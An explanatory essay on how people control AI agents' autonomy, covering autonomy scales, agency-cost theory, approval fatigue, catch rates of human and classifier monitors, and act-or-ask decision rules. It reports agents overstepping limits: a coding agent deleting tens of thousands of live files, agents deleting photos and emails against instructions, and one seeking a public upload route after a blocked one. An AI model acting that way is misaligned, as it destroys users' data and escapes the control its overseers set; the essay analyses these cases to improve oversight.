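# Human control of an agent's autonomy, and what that control costs

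## The problem of controlling an agent that makes its own decisions

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Anyone who hands work to an agent must choose how many of its decisions to direct or check. Checking takes time and attention, while leaving the agent to decide exposes the person to its mistakes. Engineers faced this problem in the 1970s with remotely operated undersea vehicles. People now face it with AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can browse the web, run code and change files on someone's behalf.

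Suppose a company is moving 40,000 files from an old server to a new one. An employee gives the job to an AI agent in the evening and goes to bed. Her instructions are to copy each folder, check the copy against the original, delete the original, and finish before her colleagues start work at eight. At two in the morning the agent reaches a folder of contracts and finds that the new server already has a folder with the same name. Some of the files differ, and each folder has some of the newer versions. The instructions do not cover this. The agent could overwrite the folder on the new server, keep both under different names, skip the folder and go on, or stop and send the employee a message she probably won't read until seven.

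*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as a compound software system that includes one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. Software of this kind fits that definition. A controller is a person or body entitled to instruct, correct or stop the agent. The employee is a controller, and so is the company, since its IT department may shut the agent down even though it never requested the move. Control is a controller's ability to direct, correct or halt what the agent does. While the employee sleeps, she is still entitled to stop the agent, but she has very little control over it.

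Autonomy is the range of decisions the agent makes and carries out without the controller's involvement, such as the order in which it copies the folders. Scope is the set of actions the controller has authorised it to take without asking, where asking means submitting a proposed action to her before carrying it out. The agent's scope includes deleting an original after a successful check but probably not overwriting somebody's contracts, though nobody has told the agent so. If it overwrites them anyway, it exercises autonomy outside its scope. Trust is the controller's reliance on the agent to decide well without being checked, based on an estimate of its competence and its willingness to serve her aims. The employee evidently trusts the agent to copy files, but she has never considered whether she would trust it to choose between two versions of a contract.

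### How an instruction comes to be missing

In the example, the employee gave no instruction about the clash because they did not foresee it. Some gaps like this will always remain. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that it may be difficult or impossible to specify every plan and sub-goal beforehand, and that this is much of the reason for using an agent. A driverless taxi would be no use to a passenger who had to spell out each action on the way.

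A real case resembles the imagined one. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went smoothly. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says that in the last job, a script could not refresh a test copy of the project in place, and the agent wrote its own cleanup script. The test copy contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but pointed to the live files. The script followed them and deleted 48,218 live files. The story is based on the developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted. If the post is accurate, the agent had the most important instruction, to leave the originals alone, but had none about how to do the work.

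Even when there is an instruction, it can be ambiguous. If the employee had written "replace old versions", the agent would still have to decide whether a folder is old when half its files are newer. The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’* describes how the investor Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, to organise his wife's desktop. That request leaves open what the agent may move, rename or remove.

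Sometimes the instruction comes too late. If the overnight agent asks a question at two and gets the answer at seven, it has one hour left for all the work that depended on the answer. A driverless car has only a fraction of a second to avoid an accident, and Chai and Railton note that it has no time to consult anyone. In other cases the controller is awake and willing to answer but cannot be reached, because the company's network fails at two or the employee's phone has no signal.

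The remaining possibility is that the agent received the instruction but has since lost it from memory. A language model works from a limited amount of text at a time, so the surrounding software may compress older material during a long task. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails she might archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the system appears to have lost the rule while compressing the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting emails, and she could not stop it from her phone. When she asked whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. That reply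 is only weak evidence against memory loss, because her question had just restated the rule.

The remedy depends on what has gone wrong. If an instruction is absent or ambiguous, the agent can ask, but only if it notices the problem, and it may overlook an ambiguity when one reading looks obvious. If the answer will come too late or the channel is down, the agent can see the gap but asking does not help, so somebody must have decided beforehand what it should do. An agent that has lost an instruction is in a worse position because it has no sign that anything is missing. The safeguard then has to be outside its memory, for instance in an email account that does not allow it to delete messages.

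### Asking about everything, and asking about nothing

The employee could require the agent to ask before every action. At five seconds for each of 40,000 files, she would spend more than 55 hours approving copies, and the agent could not work while she slept. Copying the files herself would be quicker. Long before the end, she would also start approving requests without reading them, a habit that people who study agents call approval fatigue.

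Even careful approval protects only against the actions that an agent submits. Claude Cowork did ask Davidov for permission to delete temporary Office files, and he granted it. By his account the agent then deleted a folder with fifteen years of family photographs by accident while renaming things, a step on which it had not consulted him. (He later found a route to recovery, because Apple keeps files for 30 days after they leave its cloud storage.)

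If an agent never asks for approval, no one reviews its decisions before they take effect. Had the agent submitted its cleanup script to the developer first, the developer could have caught the error before the script ran. Instead, the script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, and a person watching the screen could have saved only some of them. Feng and colleagues add that simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes. For example, if the overnight agent wrongly concludes that the contracts folder on the new server is the complete one, it may delete the original as a duplicate and then treat every later clash the same way.

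They do allow that an agent may do better alone when the material is so complex that users would introduce errors, or when it works in a closed environment where its actions cannot affect anything outside. Rehearsing the file move on a disposable copy of both servers would qualify, but the move itself would not, so the employee needs an arrangement between the extremes.

### Scales of automation and autonomy

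The best-known ranking of such arrangements comes from a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). It sets out ten levels of automation, from a human who does the whole job to a computer that decides and acts without involving the human. The middle levels matter most for the overnight agent. At level five, the computer carries out its chosen action if the human approves. At level six, it informs the human and goes ahead unless the human stops it in time. At level seven, it acts first and reports afterwards. The difference between levels five and six is very large when the controller is asleep, because an unanswered message halts the work at level five but lets it proceed at level six.

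A single ladder, however, assigns one level to the whole job, and Sheridan himself later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the descriptions of the levels. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so describing an agent's autonomy takes four separate ratings. The overnight agent could list all the files and compare the versions on its own, leave the employee to choose between two versions, and then carry out her choice automatically.

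The same paper proposes that designers choose levels of automation first by their effects on human performance, and then by criteria such as the automation's reliability and the negative consequences of its decisions and actions. Human performance comes first because automation changes what people do and can require new coordination from them, as well as taking work away. For example, an employee who no longer copies files must now judge proposals about files she has not looked at.

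Feng and colleagues based their scale for AI agents on the role left to the user, whom they define as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. The last column below applies their five roles to the contracts folder.

| Role of the user | What the agent does | What happens with the contracts folder |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (level 1) | Helps on demand, while the user plans and directs the work | The employee finds the clash and tells the agent which files to copy |
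| Collaborator (level 2) | Shares the planning and the work with the user, who can take over at any time | The employee sorts out the contracts while the agent copies other folders |
| Consultant (level 3) | Leads the work and seeks the user's expertise and preferences | The agent asks how the company treats duplicate contracts, then works out a solution |
| Approver (level 4) | Turns to the user only for blockers and consequential actions | The agent proposes to keep both folders and waits for a yes |
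| Observer (level 5) | Makes every decision; the user can read the log or use an emergency off-switch | The agent keeps both folders and records that it did |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) grades the risk of agents that organisations build for their own use. It adopts the scale's five levels and applies stricter governance to the higher ones.

Each level of autonomy assumes a user who fills the role it assigns. If an agent is designed to need a user's approval and that user is asleep, it must either halt or act as though the user were an observer, even though no one is watching. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That may be true of what developers intend, but an agent of a lower level can still run for hours with no one overseeing it.

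### Ability, permission and access

Writers use "autonomy" in two senses. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz review definitions that treat it as a machine's capability to do something by itself, and others that treat it as a relation between the machine and a person. They put Sheridan's levels in the second group because the levels assume that the machine can do the work and specify who is responsible for starting it, ending it or intervening. Chai and Railton, by contrast, treat autonomy as one of an agent's capacities.

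An agent's ability and its permission to act alone can vary separately. Feng and colleagues point out that a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and that a weaker one can work alone on a simple, well-bounded task. They therefore treat autonomy as the developer's decision, so a better model does not automatically have more of it. Their proposal for measuring autonomy is harder to reconcile with this view. An evaluator would run the agent without help, add user involvement round by round until the agent passed an accuracy threshold, and assign a level based on how much help it had needed. An agent that passed every task unaided would count as level five. This test measures how much autonomy an agent could handle, which is useful to know before granting any, but not how much the developer has chosen to give it.

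Access is different from both. The overnight agent needs technical rights to delete files on the old server and write files on the new one, and those rights also let it overwrite the contracts. When an agent's access extends beyond its scope, only its judgement keeps it within bounds. SmarterArticles reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which, across thousands of tests, agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2 per cent of runs. Many of these oversteps may have been harmless, and the test conditions may not match ordinary use. Even so, the rate is high enough that an employee who has written down a limit should not assume the agent will keep to it.

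### What the right amount of autonomy depends on

How reliable the agent is matters first, and reliability belongs to an agent at a particular task in particular surroundings. Goodrich and colleagues offer a measure that they call fulfilment. They take all the courses of events that a robot's program can produce within a time limit and calculate the share that reach the goal:

fulfilment = successful courses of events ÷ possible courses of events

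A value of one means that the robot never needs help. A thermostat with a strong enough air conditioner and enough time scores one at keeping a room cool, though it can do almost nothing else. The value changes when the surroundings change, as they did when Yue's agent moved from a small test inbox to a large real one.

The next consideration is the stakes, meaning what a correct action gains, what a wrong one loses, and whether anyone can undo it. Even a small task can have high stakes. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the professor also lost a year of lecture notes. In the developer's case, the deletion included the stored history he could have used to restore the files. If the overnight agent keeps both folders under different names, it may cause some confusion in the morning, but if it overwrites one, it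 may destroy the only copy of a signed contract.

Whether an agent should ask also depends on the controller's reliability and availability. Asking helps little if she cannot tell a right proposal from a wrong one, and she may judge worse at two in the morning than at nine. Asking also takes her attention and delays the agent while it waits. These factors can favor different decisions. An agent that is usually right about contracts may still need to ask before overwriting one, while a mediocre agent can safely rename a folder without asking if the old name is easy to restore.

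People do not always set autonomy at the level these quantities imply. Parasuraman and Riley found that trust, mental workload and risk can all influence whether operators use automation, but that operators' choices are hard to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ greatly. They call overreliance "misuse" and link it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. An employee who has watched an agent copy 10,000 files without a fault may well let it settle the contracts too, even though the copying gave her no evidence of how it chooses between two versions.

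## What it costs to keep an agent under control

The cost of control is everything a controller gives up to keep it. Some of this cost is easy to count, such as the 55 hours the employee would spend approving 40,000 file copies. Much of the rest is work the agent never did, or did worse, because someone stopped it or told it to do something else.

### The parts of the cost

Controlling an agent most obviously takes the controller's attention. Before she can answer a request properly, she has to recall what the agent is doing and picture what the action would change. Olsen and Goodrich observe in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that this mental work outweighs the physical work of operating the controls in most situations. Even a short answer can therefore take a lot of effort. To settle the clash over the contracts, the employee would have to open both folders and compare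 the versions just to answer "keep both".

Control also delays work, and the delay grows even while the controller is doing nothing. If the agent asks a question at two and she answers at seven after ten seconds' thought, control has taken ten seconds of her attention and five hours of the company's work. The company could shorten the delay by paying someone to stay up, but that would take more of someone's attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a rough indication of how interruptions affect output. Auto mode replaces most of the coding agent's requests for permission with an automated check. Among business customers that adopted it, people who used it submitted about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are bundles of code changes proposed for a project. Those people may have been the busier programmers to begin with, and a count of pull requests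 doesn't measure the quality of the code.

Control also blocks good actions. A controller may refuse a proposal that was right, or forbid a whole class of actions because a few of them are harmful. If the company forbids the overnight agent to delete anything, the agent cannot destroy a contract, but it also cannot remove the originals it has already copied and checked, which was part of the job. A sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, can also block useful actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability before the agent can use it.

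A log of refusals does not show what would have happened without them, so it is hard to tell how many good actions a control has blocked. At the software company Gusto, the automated check refused at least one action in about 10 per cent of sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is effective without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure is equally consistent with a check that blocks a fair number of harmless commands.

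Finally, the controller makes mistakes too. Suppose the agent would have kept both contracts folders, but the employee, woken at two, tells it to overwrite the newer one, thinking it is the older. The company has used her time and got a worse decision than the agent would have made alone. Interventions can also come too early. Olsen and Goodrich note that users who do not trust a robot step in much sooner, and some of those interventions will interrupt work that was going well.

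The balance of these drawbacks depends on the form of control. A flat ban on deletion requires almost no attention once it is in place, but it blocks every good deletion along with the bad ones. Case-by-case approval lets the good deletions through but requires more attention and more waiting.

### Monitoring, bonding and residual loss

Economists worked out a general account of such costs for companies, where the agent is a manager and the controllers are the owners. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves delegating some decisions. They divide the cost of the relationship into three parts:

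agency costs = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Jensen and Meckling's main example is a man who owns and runs a firm. While he owns all of it, he bears the full cost of a needlessly grand office. If he sells 5 per cent of the shares, each dollar he spends on the office costs him only 95 cents, so he spends somewhat more. Monitoring is what the outside shareholders spend to limit this, and in Jensen and Meckling's usage it includes budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as watching what the manager does. Bonding is what the manager himself spends or gives up to guarantee his conduct, for instance by paying for an outside audit or accepting contractual limits on his decisions. They acknowledge that such limits also leave him less free to take profitable opportunities. The residual loss is the damage from any remaining divergence between his decisions and the shareholders'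 interests.

Residual loss falls as monitoring or bonding rises. Jensen and Meckling assume that each additional unit of monitoring reduces the loss by less than the one before. The first audit stops the most blatant spending, and later audits uncover less. The firm's value is what it would be worth if the manager diverted nothing, minus what he still diverts and the cost of monitoring him. The invented figures below show at what point the owners should stop adding monitoring.

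| Spent on monitoring | Residual loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $10,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 |
| $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| $30,000 | $32,000 | $62,000 |

Spending $20,000 on monitoring is best, even though the manager still diverts $40,000, because the next $10,000 would save only $8,000. Ending the abuse entirely would cost the owner more than it saved. Jensen and Meckling also warn against concluding from the remaining loss that delegation is wasteful. That conclusion compares the firm with a world in which agents obey at no cost, and they liken it to calling an economy inefficient because iron ore is scarce. Likewise, the overnight agent's mistakes and the cost of checking it should be compared only with something the company could actually do, such as having the employee copy the files herself.

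Much of this applies to software. When the employee reads the agent's log or approves a deletion, she is monitoring. The contracts the agent overwrites anyway are residual loss. Bonding is harder to apply because a program has no money to pledge, but its developer can bear the cost instead. Anthropic, for example, designed its automated check never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, and it stopped charging most subscribers for the computing that the check uses. In Jensen and Meckling's model, who pays for the monitoring makes no difference. Investors offer less for shares in a firm whose manager needs watching, so the original owner bears the cost either way. Customers presumably also pay less for an agent they have to check all day.

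The theory assumes a manager who looks after his own interests, whereas an AI agent can overwrite the wrong contract through misjudgment alone. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) adapts the principal-agent framework to long-lived personal AI agents. It measures how such an agent behaves and disclaims any suggestion that the agent wants its position or feels loyalty. The three-part division still applies, because a loss counts whether it came from greed or from a mistake.

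Jensen and Meckling's model leaves out the controller's own errors. It assumes that more monitoring always reduces what the manager diverts, and that a monitor never replaces a right decision with a wrong one. That last assumption can fail when the agent is better at its task than the person checking it, and extra monitoring can then increase the residual loss.

Monitoring also does little to prevent the kind of loss that Jensen and Meckling think is probably the most important. As a manager's share of the firm shrinks, he has less reason to look for profitable new ventures. An auditor can question a bill for carpets, but the accounts don't show ventures that nobody proposed. Approval of an AI agent's actions has the same limit, because the employee can refuse a bad way of handling the contracts but can't approve a good one that the agent never suggests.

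### How many agents one person can run

Robotics researchers have a formula for the attention part of the cost. It uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot goes on working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long she needs to get it going again. Olsen and Goodrich first calculate the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up:

share of attention = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

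The number of robots she can run at once, called the fan-out, is one divided by that share, which simplifies to:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If an agent can be left alone for 45 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a person's attention, it takes 5 of every 50 minutes, or a tenth of her time, so she can run ten such agents. The "+ 1" is the agent she is dealing with at the moment. She has time for nine others in the 45 minutes before it needs her again.

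By this formula, either doubling the neglect time to 90 minutes or halving the interaction time raises the fan-out to nineteen. In practice the two times are linked. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can reason on its own for a long time once it has instructions in formal logic, but its operator spends so long writing them that she gains nothing. If an agent runs for 90 minutes only after 15 minutes of careful briefing, one person can run seven of them, fewer than before. Slowing the robot down also raises neglect time, because the robot takes longer to get stuck, but it doesn't get any more done.

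Ten is an upper limit. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the underlying model assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from one robot to the next in sequence and is never interrupted by a false alarm. Real operators lose time at each switch. If the employee needs two minutes to remember what an agent was doing before she can help it, each visit takes seven minutes, and the fan-out drops from ten to about seven.

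Agents also sometimes need help at the same time. Ten agents at 5 minutes each fill the whole 50-minute cycle. If three of them stop together, the third waits ten minutes before the operator looks at it, and any agent that stops in the meantime waits longer. Later versions of the formula include waiting and switching times for this reason. Olsen and Goodrich themselves add two other limits. An operator can remember only so much about each robot, and a task may not have room for more robots. Two targets need at most two robots, however easy the robots are to manage, and ten agents rearranging the same folder would mostly interfere with one another.

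Interaction time is hard to measure because an observer can't tell whether an operator is thinking about a robot or daydreaming. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead measure the fan-out and the time a robot stays active, then use the equation to calculate the interaction effort. One way to find the fan-out is to give an operator more robots than she can handle and count, at intervals, how many are working effectively.

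For software agents, the greatest difficulty is with neglect time itself, because it depends on a decline in performance, and performance can look excellent while something is going badly wrong. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that closes in rapidly on its target while driving into a dead end. The cleanup script that deleted a developer's live files was also working fast. An agent may run well for 45 minutes on average and still, once in a few hundred runs, do something ruinous in the tenth minute. A person keeping ten agents busy may not be in a position to notice when one does.

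### How approval loses its value with use

The formula also gives five minutes of attention the same value every time, which is doubtful for approvals. Anthropic's engineers report approval fatigue among Claude Code users, and in August 2026 the company published figures on its extent.

Users approved 97 per cent of the permission prompts that Claude Code showed them. We can't tell from that figure alone how carefully they checked, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic concedes, and even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. The company needed to know the catch rate, which is the probability that a controller stops a wrong action when asked to approve it.

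The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) stopped the command. An automated classifier, which judges each proposed action in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

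The testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate did not change with the length of the session.

By Anthropic's count, the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers stopped 6 that the classifier let through. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands. Having a person review commands alongside the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate by just over half a percentage point, while interrupting that person throughout the session.

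The exact numbers are uncertain for several reasons. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study in the announcement that made the classifier the default for most subscribers. The testers were not working on their own code, and people may read more closely when their own work is at risk. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, which would mean the true rate is even lower. The drop after 50 prompts could partly reflect which testers got that far, since those who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also does not say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random.

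The comparison with the classifier is also incomplete, because Anthropic doesn't report how often either side blocked a safe command. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent on this test. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that confirmation fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

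Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those that used the classifier. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm. However, it comes from people working on their own projects, and the difference is in the same direction as in the experiment.

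People do reject some of what an agent proposes. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for a whole piece of work, against 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Attention cannot explain the whole difference, because a plan gives a reader more to disagree with. Still, a person is more likely to have a useful opinion about how to reorganise a project than about the sixtieth command in a row that they are asked to approve.

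Users may bypass a control that demands too much of their attention. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

The decline also makes harmless requests a greater burden than they seem. In Jensen and Meckling's model, an extra dollar of monitoring buys less than the one before but does not undo what the earlier dollars bought, whereas an extra approval request can undo what earlier requests achieved. If the overnight agent asks the employee about fifty ordinary copies, it takes a few minutes of her time and makes her less likely to read the fifty-first request, which concerns the contracts.

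### Whether control makes an agent work less well

People often behave differently when someone controls them, unlike the agent described so far. Falk and Kosfeld tested this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One participant played the principal and another the agent. The agent started with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent chose how many points to give up, and the principal received two points for each. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the agent free to give any amount or set a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

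Agents gave less on average when the principal imposed a minimum of 5 or 10 points than when the principal left them free. If agents were purely selfish, imposing a minimum would always raise what they gave, from nothing to the minimum. With a minimum of 5, they gave about 25 points when free and about 12 when controlled. With a minimum of 10, they gave about 23 and 17.5. Only at 20 were the two averages roughly equal, because the higher minimum made up for the lost goodwill. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

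*Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) reports four repetitions of the versions with minimums of 5 and 10, with 476 participants in all. Some agents again gave less when controlled, but the effect was mostly small and usually did not cancel the direct benefit of the minimum. The original experiment therefore shows that control can backfire with people, but gives a poor estimate of how often it will. A student giving points to a stranger is also in a different situation from an employee with a salary and a career.

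The explanation concerns human motivation, and it would be a mistake to apply it to AI agents by analogy. No published study appears to have run Falk and Kosfeld's game with them. The nearest work is an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues, described in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), in which language models acting as principals chose between incentive, trust and bonus contracts, and models acting as agents chose how much costly effort to make. The models favoured enforceable incentives over arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation brought their behaviour closer to what game theory predicts. This is evidence about which contracts models choose, not about whether a model does less for a principal who restricts it.

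An AI agent can respond to an obstacle by looking for another route, which has nothing to do with resentment. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. That obstacle was a technical failure, but a refused permission could lead to the same search. A controller who refuses an agent one route may therefore have to check the alternative it finds as well.

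## How an agent decides whether to act or ask

In the late 1990s, a Microsoft Research program called LookOut read each email its user opened and estimated whether she would want to arrange a meeting. It could then open her calendar and fill in an appointment, ask her first, or do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out the calculation behind that choice. The same reasoning applies to an agent that is about to overwrite a folder of contracts.

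### Three options and two thresholds

LookOut began with the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Opening the calendar is worth more if she does than if she doesn't, and the expected value of acting is the average of those two values, weighted by the probability. Horvitz calculates the expected value of doing nothing in the same way. As the probability rises, the expected value of acting rises and that of doing nothing falls, until the two are equal. The program should act only when the probability is above that point.

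The program can also ask the user. A needless question is usually less annoying than a needless appointment, but a user who did want the appointment would rather have it without the question. Asking is therefore best when the probability that the user wants the appointment is in the middle of the range. This gives two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

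The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is absorbed in other work, an unwanted calendar window does more harm, so the program should be surer before it opens one. It should act on weaker evidence when she is in a hurry, because missing a chance to help then does more harm. LookOut let users set the values of the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

### When the controller can be wrong

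Horvitz assigns one value to asking when the user wants the service and another to asking when she doesn't. He doesn't separately account for a user who approves the wrong action. This omission hardly matters for a calendar window, which she can close, but it matters a great deal for an agent that deletes files.

Suppose an agent has an action in mind. With probability p the action is right and gains G, and otherwise it is wrong and loses L. If the agent asks, the controller stops a wrong action with probability d (her catch rate) and mistakenly stops a right one with probability f. Asking costs c, which covers her attention and the delay. An action that she stops is worth nothing, the same as one the agent never attempts. The three options then have these values:

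acting = pG − (1 − p)L

asking = p(1 − f)G − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c

doing nothing = 0

Subtracting the first line from the second shows when asking beats acting:

d(1 − p)L − f·p·G > c

The first term is the loss the controller prevents by catching errors, and the second is the gain she loses by refusing good actions. For asking her to be worthwhile, the first must exceed the second by more than the loss that asking her causes.

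Suppose the overnight agent is deciding whether to overwrite a folder it has classified as an old duplicate. The agent has a 0.98 probability of being right. A right action scores 10, a wrong one scores −400, and asking the employee subtracts 1. She refuses 2 per cent of right actions. The figures are illustrative, except for the lower catch rate in the table, 0.136, which Anthropic measured among its testers.

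| | Wrong action loses 400 | Wrong action loses 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 1.8 | −10.2 |
| Ask an attentive controller (d = 0.9) | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Ask an inattentive controller (d = 0.136) | 1.7 | −8.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Asking an attentive controller is worth more than four times as much as acting. Asking an inattentive one is worth slightly less than acting, because she lets most errors through and asking her still takes time. If a wrong action loses 1,000, the agent loses on average whether it acts or asks an inattentive controller, so it should leave the folder alone. Her approval would make the overwrite look safer but do little to reduce the risk.

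At a loss of 400, asking is worthwhile only if the controller catches at least 15 per cent of wrong actions. Anthropic's testers were just above that rate early in a session and well below it later, so an agent would gain a little by asking them early and lose by asking them late. Sending the controller fewer requests and making each one easier to judge would be a better remedy than having the agent stop asking. Raising the catch rate from 13.6 to 90 per cent adds 6.1 to the value of every request, far more than the agent can gain by choosing between acting alone and asking a controller who misses most wrong actions.

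The catch rate also changes how confident the agent should be before it acts alone:

| | Do nothing if p is | Ask if p is | Act if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive controller | below 82.3% | 82.3% to 99.7% | above 99.7% |
| Inattentive controller | below 97.5% | 97.5% to 97.8% | above 97.8% |

With the inattentive controller, the range in which asking is best has almost vanished.

LookOut could also choose to do less. If it could not work out the exact time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing at an hour. The overnight agent could keep both folders under different names. If keeping both gains only 7 when it is right but loses only 5 when it is wrong, it is worth 6.8 at the same p, which is slightly less than asking an attentive controller and four times as much as asking an inattentive one. An agent will miss this option if it only compares overwriting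 with asking about overwriting.

The rule assumes that the agent values outcomes as the controller does, and that the controller's answer arrives in time to be useful. It also counts a right action as equally good whether or not the agent asked first, which people don't always do. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw. They most wanted the agent to ask before it emailed a professor, rating that wish 4.65 out of 5, although the researchers had classed the stakes as only moderate. Checking an assignment before submission had higher stakes but did not provoke the same reaction. Some students regretted letting the agent act without a preview even when they rated the result a success.

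Pochampally and colleagues attribute the reaction to the email being both irreversible and visible to someone else. The study included only one such task, so it can't separate the effects of those two properties from the effects of everything else about writing to a professor. Still, it suggests that L should include the harm of having something sent in one's name without permission, and that some of this harm occurs even when the email is good.

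### From rejecting a case to choosing who decides

C. K. Chow had already solved a simpler version of the problem for pattern-recognition machines, such as those that read printed characters. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), he allowed the machine to reject a character instead of naming it, which in practice usually means passing it to a person. If a correct reading costs nothing, the machine should reject a character whenever the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds this threshold:

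cost of rejecting ÷ cost of an error

Chow also showed that if the threshold is 1 per cent, lowering it just enough for the machine to reject a hundred more characters would catch about one more error. Someone who finds a hundred characters too many to read for the sake of one error should therefore set the threshold higher.

The act-or-ask rule reduces to Chow's when the controller is perfect, catching every wrong action and refusing no right ones. With L at 400 and c at 1, the agent should then ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 in 400. For an imperfect controller, rearranging the inequality gives

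chance of being wrong > (c + fG) ÷ (dL + fG)

which comes to about 1 in 300 for the attentive employee and 1 in 45 for the inattentive one. The worse the controller, the more doubtful the agent has to be before a question is worth her time.

Chow's machine incurs the same penalty for every rejection, no matter who receives the character or how hard it is to read. But controllers are better at some decisions than others. Suppose the overnight agent is equally unsure which of two contracts is in force and whether a database file is corrupt. The employee negotiated the contracts but has never opened a database. If the agent considered only its own confidence, it would ask about both problems or neither, when it should ask only about the contracts.

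Madras, Pitassi and Zemel addressed this in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), which introduced the term "learning to defer". They train a model on past cases and a person's decisions on them, so that the model learns where that person tends to be right. The model can then keep a case that is hard for it if the person would probably do worse, or hand over a fairly easy one if the person would do better. If the person is equally reliable on all cases, the method reduces to Chow-style rejection. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) later supplied a training objective that, given enough data, leads to the best division of cases between model and expert.

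Learning to defer replaces the single d and f with values that depend on the case. These values are hard to get because the method needs a record of the controller's decisions on similar cases, along with the right answers, and few people have such a record of how they review an agent's commands. The record also goes out of date as the controller's workload changes. If the agent learned her catch rate in a week with ten requests a day, it will overestimate that rate in a week with two hundred a day.

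### Where the probability comes from

All these rules depend on p, which an agent has to estimate. LookOut used a text classifier that its developers had trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. It could rely on the classifier's estimates partly because it faced the same narrow question every time, whereas an agent moving files faces a different one at almost every step.

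One approach is to have a language model report its own uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent produces its reasoning, an action and a set of numbers between 0 and 1 at each step. The numbers rate the kinds of uncertainty specified in its prompt. This method is easy to add to an existing agent, but the numbers are not necessarily probabilities.

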